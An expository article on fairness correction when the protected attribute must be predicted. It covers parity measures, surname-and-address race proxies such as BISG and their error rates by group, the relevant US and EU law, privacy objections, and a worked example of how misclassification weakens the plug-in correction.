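# Fairness correction with a predicted protected attribute: how errors in guessing the group carry into the corrected predictions

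## Fairness between groups when group membership is unknown

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies systematic differences in a model's predictions between groups of people, such as races or sexes, and ways to correct them. Many corrections require each person's group as an input, but often nobody has recorded it, or the people who run the model are not allowed to use it.

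In the United States, a car lender may not discriminate by race in any aspect of a credit transaction under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) summarises. With a few exceptions, it also may not ask applicants their race, under the federal consumer finance regulator's rules (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The duty not to discriminate narrowed on July 21, 2026, when the regulation began to state that the act creates no liability for policies that merely have unequal effects, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). But a lender that wants to check whether its scores run lower for one race, and to close any gap, still lacks the data on applicants' race that would show it.

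In this example, race is the protected attribute S, the group membership across which predictions should be fair. Other facts about an applicant, such as income and debts, are the features X, and what we want to predict, such as repayment, is the outcome Y. The uncorrected model is trained for accuracy alone, before any fairness correction. If accuracy is measured by average squared error, the best possible uncorrected model is the conditional expectation η(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people with features x.

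### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity holds when predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the share of yes decisions is the same in every group. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A, parity requires it to approve 60 of 100 in group B, so approving only 45 would violate parity.

A continuous prediction, such as a credit score or a salary, has to meet a stricter condition than equal group averages. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) requires that for every threshold t, the share of people with a prediction of at most t be the same in each group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) states the same condition in terms of quantiles, so that the groups must have the same median prediction, the same 90th percentile, and the same value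 at every other quantile.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds as a replacement for parity. Equalised odds compares people who have the same true outcome. Groups must have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same approval rate among applicants who would default (the false positive rate).

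The two criteria can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 50 of 100 in group B.

| Lending policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 80 | 50 | Fails | Holds |
| Approve 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters | 64 + 2 = 66 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Fails | Holds |
| Approve 60 in each group, repayers first | 60 + 0 | 50 + 10 | Holds | Fails |

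Under the last policy, the true positive rate is 100% in group B and 75% in group A, and the false positive rate is 20% in group B and zero in group A. Hardt and colleagues object to parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. They add that a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

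Their argument depends on the outcome being a fair standard, which may be true of loan default. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) gives a hiring example in which the outcome is whether a human recruiter would consider the candidate qualified, so a biased recruiter makes the outcome biased. Equalizing error rates measured against that recruiter's judgement would carry the bias into the model. Demographic parity does not refer to the outcome, which is its main attraction in hiring because the recruiter may be biased, but a weakness in lending if default is a fair standard.

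### Predicting with and without the attribute

In the aware setting, the model has access to the true attribute when it makes a prediction and can treat the same features differently depending on the group. In the unaware setting, the attribute is not available, so the prediction has to be a function of the features alone. According to Divol and Gaucher, this happens because the law may prohibit direct use of the attribute or because the data may be missing at prediction time.

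"Unaware" means that group membership is unknown at the time of prediction, but developers may know more during training. Lenders must ask home-loan applicants about race for monitoring, so a bank that makes both mortgages and car loans can have race data for its mortgage customers but not its car-loan customers. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, mention health plans that could ask new members for their race and ethnicity but could not get this information from existing members. Developers therefore train many models on data that records the group for some people, then apply them to people whose group is unrecorded.

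It might seem that a model that never receives the attribute could not treat groups differently. It can, because other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these features redundant encodings. A small example from Chen and colleagues shows the effect with two neighbourhoods and 100 applicants from each of two races:

| Neighbourhood | Applicants of race A | Applicants of race B | Decision |
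|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | Approve all |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | Reject all |

The lender looks only at income. It approves 70% of one race and 30% of the other.

The same thing happens with continuous predictions. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, built an artificial dataset with the outcome 2X₁ − X₂ plus noise. The formula does not include group membership, and X₂ is unrelated to group membership. But X₁ averages +γ in one group and −γ in the other, where the researchers set γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the best uncorrected model uses only X₁ and X₂, yet its average predictions for the two groups differ by 2, which is one standard deviation of the predictions within either group.

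Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not keep it out of the corrected model. Divol and Gaucher proved, for two groups and under mild assumptions, that the most accurate predictor satisfying parity in the unaware setting depends on two quantities, the uncorrected prediction and a measure of how strongly the person's features point to one group. In effect, the model infers the group. They regard this as a problem because a feature unrelated to the outcome can then change someone's prediction only because it is informative about race or sex.

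### Measuring the gap

Real models rarely satisfy parity exactly, so researchers need a number for how far off they are. Consider five applicants in each group, with these scores in ascending order:

| | Lowest | | | | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Group B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 54 |

The difference in means is 70 − 54 = 16 points. This measure is easy to explain, and for a yes-or-no decision it equals the difference in approval rates. For scores, it can be zero even when the groups' distributions differ greatly. For example, if everyone in one group scores 60, while half of the other group scores 40 and half scores 80, both means are 60.

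The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance catches such cases. It uses each group's cumulative distribution F(t), the share of the group with a score of at most t, and takes the largest vertical difference between the two curves:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

In the table, two of the five people in group A score 60 or less, and four of the five in group B do. The difference in proportions is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so the KS distance is 0.4. Whatever single cut-off a lender picks, the approval rates of the two groups therefore differ by at most 40 percentage points. KS is zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

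The KS distance does not measure how far apart the scores are. If everyone in group A scores 60 and everyone in group B scores 60.1, the KS distance is 1, its maximum, though the gap would matter to almost nobody. The total variation (TV) distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the two groups' probabilities of scoring in the set, has the same defect to a greater degree. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, call it extremely sensitive to small changes in the distributions.

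The Wasserstein-2 distance (W₂) measures how far the scores of one group would have to move to match those of the other. For scores on a line, the cheapest way to match them is by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. One then averages the squared differences and takes the square root. In terms of the quantile functions Q, which give the score at each rank u between 0 and 1,

W₂² = ∫ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))² du.

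The five pairs in the table differ by 20, 20, 20, 20 and 0 points, which gives a W₂ of about 17.9. For the scores of 60 and 60.1, W₂ is 0.1. W₂ is also zero only under exact parity, and it is in the units of the prediction, so a gap in predicted salaries is measured in money. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that a small enough Wasserstein gap guarantees a small KS distance, provided the predictions have a bounded density, meaning that they do not pile up at single values as they do in the 60 and 60.1 example.

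### The price of a smaller gap

A correction that narrows the gap moves predictions away from the most accurate ones. Plotting the lowest achievable prediction error against the remaining gap gives a curve. It runs from the uncorrected model, which has the lowest error and the widest gap, to the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity exactly. A predictor above the curve has more error than its gap requires.

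Chzhen and Schreuder found the exact shape of this curve for the aware setting, measuring the gap by squared Wasserstein-2 distances and the error by squared loss. At each point on the curve, every person's prediction moves the same fraction m of the way from the uncorrected value to the fully fair one. The gap then falls to (1 − m)² of its original size, and the extra error is m² times the extra error under exact parity.

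| Fraction of the way moved | Squared gap that remains | Share of the full accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 29% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 68% | 10% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Removing half of the squared gap adds less than a tenth of the prediction error that full parity would add, while removing the last tenth of the squared gap adds more than half of it. This is one reason many researchers do not aim for exact parity. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, consider full parity often too restrictive for continuous predictions and propose enforcing it only at chosen score thresholds or quantile levels. A lender with one approval cut-off, for example, might need parity only at that cut-off.

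How much accuracy a full correction loses depends on the data. Generali Lince and colleagues applied a full correction, with the true attribute available, to several public datasets. When they predicted the first-year grades of American law students, with white and non-white students as the groups, the mean squared error rose by about 3%. When they predicted violent crime rates in American communities, grouped by majority race, it rose by about 64%. In the crime data, the features that predict the outcome are also closely related to race, so removing the influence of race also removes much of the information useful for prediction.

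The choice of gap measure also affects whose predictions change and by how much. In the same work, a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance moved everyone's prediction part of the way. A penalty on total variation left some people's predictions unchanged and merged others completely, starting with those that needed the least change to merge. Two models can therefore remove the same share of the gap but treat a given applicant quite differently.

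Corrections are simpler in the aware setting, where each person's group is known, than in the unaware setting, where it is not. In the aware setting, each group gets its own correction map, a function that moves its predictions onto a distribution shared by all groups. The plug-in correction extends this method to people whose group is unknown. A group classifier, trained on people whose group is on record, estimates the probability that a person with given features belongs to each group. The lender then applies the correction for known groups as if the classifier's guess were correct.

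If the classifier mistakes an applicant from group B for a member of group A, the applicant will get group A's correction. In the lending example, that would lower a score that should have gone up. How do such errors affect the correction as a whole?

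## How the missing attribute is predicted, and how often the prediction is wrong

A lender that does not know an applicant's race can estimate it from the applicant's name and address. This works in the United States because many surnames are far more common in one racial group than in others and many neighbourhoods are segregated. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed in 2009, is the standard method for turning a name and address into a probability of belonging to each group.

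### How BISG works

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, described its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). It looks up the surname in a census table that lists the racial make-up of the people with that name, which gives P(race | surname). It then finds the block group, a small census area, that contains the address. For each race, it calculates what share of all American adults of that race live there, which gives P(place | race). BISG multiplies the two numbers for each race and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) gives the formula as

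P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where r is a race, s the surname and g the place, and the sum runs over all races r′.

For example, an applicant might have the surname Williams. In the 2010 census, about 46% of people with this surname were White and 48% were Black. The population figures in this example are illustrative round numbers.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
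| Share of people named Williams | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Adults in the block group | 800 | 120 | 80 |
| Adults in the country | 160 million | 30 million | 50 million |
| Adults of this race living here, per million | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Surname share × place share | 2.30 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| Divided by the total of 4.32 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 2.2% |

In this block group, 12% of adults are Black, but the surname raises the applicant's probability of being Black to 44.5%. If the same applicant lived in a block group with 300 White, 600 Black and 100 other adults, the probability would be about 91%.

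By Bayes' rule, the exact probability is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r, s), where the last term is the chance of living in place g given both race r and surname s. BISG replaces that term with P(g | r), which is correct only if, among people of the same race, surname gives no information about where they live. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that this assumption can fail for Asian Americans, because the census category combines Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese families, who often have different surnames and live in different places.

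A common extension, BIFSG, adds the first name as another factor in the product. It needs the stronger assumption, stated in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), that surname, first name and place are all independent of one another once race is known. The Census Bureau did not publish a table of first names by race until April 2026. Its new tables, from the 2020 census, cover 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names, each held by at least 100 people.

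About 10% of Americans have a surname that is too rare for the table. For them, BISG usually falls back on the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The CFPB instead dropped such people, and lost 12% of the mortgage applications in its test sample, nearly all because of unlisted surnames. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in Florida and North Carolina had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters.

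### Other group classifiers

Machine learning can use parts of a name that a census table cannot. Dasanaike and Imai convert each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names with similar spelling or origin get similar numbers. A neural network learns from the listed names how these numbers relate to race, then predicts race for unlisted ones. *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) trains a network that processes names letter by letter and combines them with 13 census measures of the neighbourhood. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) presents a version for countries without tables of names by race, which starts from lists of typical names for each group that a language model can write.

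Developers can also train a group classifier on the features that their prediction model already uses, such as income, debts and occupation. They need to know the true group of some people, but they don't need names or addresses. In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), researchers trained four types of classifier to predict the protected attribute. All four were right for 82% to 85% of people, but they made different mistakes, so the researchers could measure unfairness better with some than with others.

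Other classifiers use photographs. Dasanaike and Imai mention a 2025 study by Lee and Velez that combined BISG with an image network to predict the race of elected officials. Image classifiers can be wrong much more often for some groups than for others. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guessed sex from a face. The highest error rate among the three systems was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those systems are now old, but the study showed that a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail often for one group.

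### Measured accuracy

Researchers can test a group classifier only on people whose race is on record. Most recent studies use voter files from southern states that ask for race at registration, so the results may differ for loan applicants or in other regions.

In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested BIFSG on more than 38 million voters in six of these states. The table gives the share of voters whose most probable race under BIFSG matched the race they had reported.

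| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The method was wrong for almost half of Asian women. Marriage explains part of this, because when a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her new surname indicates his race. Dasanaike used old North Carolina voter files to check this for women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method correctly classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women using their current surnames and 50.6% using their earlier ones. For the Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

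Chalavadi and colleagues compared STRATA with older methods on about 981,000 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. They work for the company that developed STRATA. Their comparison included the Zest Race Predictor, a machine-learned classifier from Zest AI, a lending software company.

| Method | Voters it could classify | Correct among those | Non-White voters labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
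| BISG | 89.6% | 82.3% | 28.0% |
| BIFSG | 77.5% | 85.9% | 31.2% |
| Zest Race Predictor | 100% | 86.3% | 22.5% |
| STRATA | 100% | 88.8% | 17.8% |

These accuracies are less impressive given that about 65% of the voters were White. A classifier that labelled everyone White would be right 65% of the time and wrong about every non-White voter. The BISG and BIFSG figures also exclude everyone whose name was not in the researchers' tables. Counting each missing answer as an error would lower BISG's accuracy to about 73% and BIFSG's to about 66%. The first version of the company's study reported that BISG labelled 41.8% of non-White voters White, but the company retracted that number because it came from a different experiment.

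Even STRATA was much more accurate for some groups than for others. It correctly labelled 95% of White voters, 88% of Hispanic voters, 80% of Black voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 3.4% of Native Americans. The CFPB had found the same weakness in BISG on mortgage data, where the correlation between the predicted probability and reported race was 0.70 for Black applicants but 0.06 for Native Americans.

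General-purpose language models have not done better. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Dasanaike had three of them predict the race of voters in four southern states. Their average accuracy ranged from 71% in South Carolina to 78% in North Carolina. The models agreed with each other on about 85% to 87% of voters. They agreed more often than they were right, so they often made the same mistakes.

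Accuracy measures only whether the top guess was right. A correction that uses the probabilities themselves also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 70% probability of being Black, about 70% are Black. Chasalow and colleagues found that BISG is close to calibrated for Black voters, with an average calibration error of about 2 percentage points or less in Florida and about 3 in North Carolina. Calibration was noticeably worse for Asian and Hispanic voters.

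### Where the errors come from

A better classifier would remove only some of these errors, because some people's features do not determine their group. If P(S = s | x) is the true probability that a person with features x belongs to group s, the best possible label for people with those features is wrong with probability 1 − maxₛ P(S = s | x). In the first Williams example, the best label is White, which is wrong for 46.7% of people with that surname in that block group. Only additional information, such as a first name, could reduce this error rate. Black Americans are especially hard to identify by surname because they share many surnames with White Americans.

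Turning a probability into a label adds further error. Labeling the Williams applicant "White" means treating a 44.5% chance of being Black as zero. Over many people, these errors do not cancel out, because uncertain cases tend to be labeled as the larger group. When Chasalow and colleagues gave each voter in a Florida sample the most probable race, the White share of the electorate came out 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead made the White share 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low.

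Some analysts assign a label only when the probability is high, which can undercount a group. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, 11,073 applicants had reported that they were Hispanic. Counting only applicants whose predicted probability of being Hispanic was at least 80% gave a total of 8,314, about a quarter too few.

The probabilities can themselves be wrong because the classifier has learned too little. For example, BISG ignores unlisted surnames, even though they contain information. For North Carolina voters with such surnames, Dasanaike and Imai compared the predicted and true Hispanic share of each census tract, an area larger than a block group. BISG was off by 12.2 percentage points on average. An embedding of the same surnames reduced the error to 9.6 points, and a model that also used first and middle names reduced it to 3.0. The first improvement came from making better use of the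 same surname and address, and much of the second came from having more information about each person.

A classifier can also be well calibrated for one population and miscalibrated for another. BISG uses census data on the whole country, but mortgage applicants are not a random sample of the population. In 2010, Hispanic people were 14% of American adults and 7% of mortgage applicants. The CFPB suggested that this difference was one reason BISG's probabilities were too high for minority applicants. Among applicants with a Hispanic probability between 50% and 60%, for example, 47% had reported that they were Hispanic. BISG also estimated the Black share of applicants at 7.5%, but the reported share was 6.2%. A lender that trains a group classifier on its mortgage customers and then applies it to car buyers runs the same risk.

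Even a well-calibrated proxy may estimate a different probability from the one a correction requires. The predictor in Divol and Gaucher's result requires the group probability given the model's own features, whereas BISG estimates it given name and address. Suppose a credit model uses income and debts. Two applicants with identical incomes and debts may have different BISG probabilities, and a correction based on those probabilities would give them different scores because of their names or addresses, which the credit model doesn't use.

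Errors related to the outcome are the hardest to deal with. Chalavadi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Argyle and Barber, note that BISG often labels minority residents of wealthy neighbourhoods as White. Black applicants in those neighbourhoods probably have higher incomes and credit scores than other Black applicants. If BISG labels them White, the people it labels Black will have lower average scores than all Black applicants, and a correction fitted to that group will start from the wrong distribution. Dasanaike and Imai found a similar pattern by income among voters with unlisted surnames, but it became much weaker when they used full names. Much of the pattern may therefore come from BISG relying on the neighbourhood when it has no information about the name.

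Marriage produces errors of this kind too. Dasanaike found that among Asian women registered with one of the two main US parties, 51.9% of those living with an Asian partner were Democrats, compared with 35.4% of those living with a White partner. The women whom a surname is most likely to misclassify therefore differ politically from other Asian women. Nobody has shown that they also differ in loan repayment, but a lender that relies on surnames could not rule this out without data on true race.

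### Who uses proxies, and for what

Most users want to measure differences between groups. The CFPB used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans and other credit for which lenders do not record race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) used race probabilities with US tax records to estimate how the benefit of the mortgage interest deduction differs by race. In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule requiring life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and test whether approvals and prices differed by race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists other areas where people have used BISG to measure disparities, including health care, voting and the experience of social media users.

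The best-known enforcement case concerned Ally Financial, a large car lender. Ally let dealers mark up the interest rates on its loans, and federal authorities concluded that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than White borrowers. There was no record of the borrowers' race, so the authorities estimated it with BISG. In December 2013, Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. The case was controversial, partly because, as Chen and colleagues report, studies had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps.

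Correcting predictions requires more accurate guesses of the protected attribute than auditing them does, because a wrong guess changes the borrower's own score instead of slightly shifting an average. Chalavadi and colleagues say that nobody should use their models for decisions about individuals, even though they report that these models were more accurate than any other method they tested.

After settling a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, built a system that uses BISG to estimate the racial mix of the people who see a housing advertisement. The system compares this with the racial mix of the people eligible to see the advertisement and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. It works with totals for an audience, whereas a fairness correction for credit scores has to produce a number for each applicant.

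### What the law allows

The American ban on asking loan applicants about race has an exception for lenders checking their own compliance. According to Chen and colleagues, such a lender may ask applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer will not affect the decision. They also write that regulators may use predicted race to look for discrimination, but lenders may not use it to make decisions. This is a serious obstacle to using the plug-in correction in lending, because the correction gives applicants different scores according to their predicted race. Race would still affect each decision, even if the lender argued that its purpose was to treat groups more equally.

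Federal policy in 2026 also reduced the incentive to close gaps. The July change to the credit rules removed liability for policies that merely have unequal effects. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing cases on that basis (Berry, August 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Regulators also withdrew support for special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for underserved communities. The CFPB rescinded its 2020 advice on these programs in June (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*), and seven federal agencies rescinded guidance that had encouraged them (Volkova, August 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

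The changes to the credit rules may not last. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that at least two lawsuits are challenging them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed a suit on October 29, 2026. A win for the challengers could restore liability for unequal effects, but it would not by itself allow lenders to adjust scores by race.

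The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, so it probably covers ethnicity predicted from a surname. Sex is not on the regulation's list of specially protected data, so developers can record and use it more easily.

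Under an exception in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, may process sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

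This exception may let a European developer use people's real ethnicity when building a correction, which would avoid guessing errors at that stage, but it does not provide the ethnicity of each new applicant. The Act is stricter about photographs. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data such as faces, except for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

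### The privacy objection

A group classifier assigns a race or religion even to people who do not want a company to know theirs. They usually do not know this has happened and cannot correct a mistake. The stored guesses could also leak, or someone could use them to discriminate. The danger is clear in Lebanon, which had a long civil war fought largely along sectarian lines. Dasanaike reports that names and localities in the Lebanese voter registry were enough to correctly predict the religious sect of 86.6% of men and 82.6% of women.

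Defenders of proxies reply that discrimination is harder to detect if nobody can compare groups, and that this harms the people who are discriminated against. They can add that an audit needs only group totals, so an auditor can calculate the probabilities, add them up and delete them without attaching a race to a named person. Encryption can also protect people who are willing to state their group, because it allows several parties to calculate a result without seeing each other's data. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* describes this as hard in practice because all the users have to be online at the same time. Encryption also cannot help when nobody has the true attribute.

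These replies are stronger for audits than for corrections. A plug-in correction needs a guess of each applicant's group when scoring them, and the guess affects the result. Deleting the guess afterwards would protect the applicant against leaks but make it harder to discover that the classifier had assigned the wrong group.

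## The procedure: predict the group, then apply that group's correction

When each person's group is known, correction maps achieve parity with the smallest possible loss of accuracy, so developers would like to reuse them when the group is unknown.

### The correction when the group is known

Chzhen and colleagues derived the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity in the aware setting. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found the same predictor independently. To correct someone's prediction, one finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in each group, and averages these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population. For two groups, + and −, with shares p₊ and p₋, the formula is

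f(x, s) = p₊Q₊(u) + p₋Q₋(u), where u = F_s(η(x, s)).

Here η(x, s) is the uncorrected prediction for a person with features x in group s. The function F_s turns it into a rank between 0 and 1, and the quantile functions Q₊ and Q₋ give each group's prediction at that rank.

Generali Lince and colleagues devised an example that shows how the correction works and how it goes wrong when the groups are guessed. Suppose an employer uses a test score between 0 and 1 to predict how well candidates will do a job. The score predicts performance perfectly (Y = X), so the uncorrected prediction is the score itself. The candidates fall into two groups of equal size, + and −. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group + and between 0.5 and 1 in group −, so the average scores are 0.5 and 0.75, a gap of 0.25.

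| Rank within group | Score in group + | Score in group − | Corrected prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 (median) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| 1 (highest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A candidate from group + with a score of x has rank x, and a candidate from group − with the same score has rank 2x − 1. Putting these ranks into the formula gives one correction map for each group:

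T₊(x) = 0.75x + 0.25 and T₋(x) = 1.5x − 0.5.

A score of 0.6 becomes 0.7 for a candidate from group + and 0.4 for one from group −. After the correction, predictions in both groups are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, so parity holds exactly.

The larger group has more influence on the result. Chzhen and colleagues explain this with salaries. Suppose 20% of candidates belong to a minority, and a minority candidate with a market salary of $40,000 has the same rank as a majority candidate with a market salary of $50,000. The correction gives both of them 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $48,000. An employer that hired both would pay $6,000 more. But the average salary across all candidates stays the same, because four majority candidates lose $2,000 each for every minority candidate who gains $8,000.

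The correction also keeps the members of each group in the same order, from lowest prediction to highest.

### Why no other route to parity costs less

When accuracy is measured by squared error, the extra error from a correction is the average squared distance between the corrected and uncorrected predictions. The rest of the error is noise that no predictor can remove. The most accurate correction therefore achieves parity while changing the predictions as little as possible.

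Suppose first that we have already chosen the distribution that both groups will share. Keeping everyone in a group in the same order moves the group onto that distribution with the smallest total squared change in scores. For example, if two candidates with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 must end up with predictions of 0.4 and 0.7, keeping their order gives squared changes of 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.05 in total. Giving the lower-scoring candidate 0.7 and the higher-scoring one 0.4 gives 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The same is true of any pair, so if a correction reverses the order of two people in a group, swapping their predictions reduces the total.

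At each rank, the formula takes the weighted average of the groups' predictions as the shared distribution's value. This average is the single number closest to those predictions in weighted squared distance. The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions.

Le Gouic and colleagues proved that full parity increases the mean squared error by exactly the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein-2 distances between each group's uncorrected predictions and the barycentre. With two groups, this increase equals p₊p₋W₂², where W₂ is the distance between the two groups' uncorrected predictions. In the example, W₂² is 1/12, so parity adds 0.25 × 1/12 = 1/48, or about 0.021.

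### Estimating the maps

A developer has to estimate the rank and quantile functions from a sample of people whose groups are recorded. Their outcomes don't need to be known, because the functions depend only on the model's predictions. Chzhen and colleagues divide each group's sample into two halves, one for finding ranks and the other for looking up predictions. They also add a tiny random number to each prediction so that people with identical predictions don't share a rank.

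This method guarantees that the expected KS distance between any two groups' corrected predictions is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people in that sample, the bound is 0.06. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and any original model. But the proof assumes that the developer knows the true group of each person whose prediction is being corrected, so the guarantee does not extend to guessed groups.

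### Correcting part of the way

An employer that finds full parity too costly can use the partial correction of Chzhen and Schreuder, which moves every prediction the same fraction of the way. As a formula, it is

f_α(x, s) = √α · η(x, s) + (1 − √α) · f(x, s),

where α is the share of the squared Wasserstein gap that the employer is willing to leave. Setting α to 0.25, for example, gives everyone the midpoint between their uncorrected and fully corrected predictions. A candidate from group + with a score of 0.6 then gets 0.65. The difference in group averages falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the added error is about 0.005.

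Developers often penalize unfairness instead of setting a target for it. Generali Lince and colleagues show that a penalty of λ times the squared Wasserstein gap gives the same mixture, with a weight of p₊p₋/(p₊p₋ + λ) on the uncorrected prediction. For two groups of equal size, λ = 0.25 gives the halfway correction.

### Using a guess in place of the group

This requires knowing which map to apply to each person. The plug-in correction uses the group classifier's output to select the map, and there are two common ways to do this.

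The hard plug-in applies the map of the most probable group, Ŝ(x), giving T_Ŝ(x)(η(x)). The soft plug-in takes the average of both maps' results, weighted by the group probabilities, giving p̂(+ | x)T₊(η(x)) + p̂(− | x)T₋(η(x)). For example, if T₊ maps a score of 0.6 to 0.7 and T₋ maps it to 0.4, a candidate with that score and a two-thirds probability of belonging to group − would get 0.4 from the hard plug-in. The soft plug-in would give them ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.5.

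Developers also have to decide which people to fit the maps on. In the substituted plug-in, they fit the maps on people whose true group is known, then use the predicted group to choose a map for each new person. In the refitted plug-in, they sort the fitting sample by predicted group and fit a map to each one. Refitting does not require anyone's true group at this stage, so a lender with race probabilities based on surnames and addresses could do it without any record of applicants' race.

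The substituted version can go wrong even if every guess is right. When the group is unknown, the uncorrected prediction has to be η(x), which does not use the group. Maps fitted to an aware model's predictions η(x, s) would assign the wrong ranks to η(x). The developer should fit each group's map to the unaware model's predictions for that group. This problem does not arise in the test-score example, where the score determines the outcome and both models make the same predictions.

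Statisticians also use "plug-in" in a different sense, for any method that puts an estimate into a formula in place of an unknown quantity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues use it this way in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*. They plug in an estimate of the uncorrected model, and their main method takes the true group as an input.

### The hard correction in the example

Suppose the employer no longer knows the candidates' groups and has to guess them from their test scores. Any candidate who scores below 0.5 must belong to group +. Above 0.5, candidates from group − are twice as common as candidates from group +, so a candidate there has a two-thirds probability of belonging to group −. The most accurate classifier therefore labels everyone below 0.5 as + and everyone above 0.5 as −. It labels all of group − and half of group + correctly, or 75% of candidates.

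The hard substituted plug-in gives these candidates

- 0.75x + 0.25 if the score is below 0.5, and
- 1.5x − 0.5 if the score is above 0.5.

Everyone in group − gets the right correction, so their average prediction is 0.625, as it would be if the employer knew the groups. The weaker half of group + also gets the right correction and averages 0.4375. The stronger half of group + gets the correction for group −, which lowers their scores instead of raising them, so they average 0.625 instead of 0.8125. Group + as a whole therefore averages 0.53125.

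The difference in group averages falls from 0.25 to 0.625 − 0.53125 = 0.09375, and the KS distance from 0.5 to 0.25. The gap between the groups' cumulative distributions is largest at a prediction of 0.625, which half of group − but only a quarter of group + exceeds.

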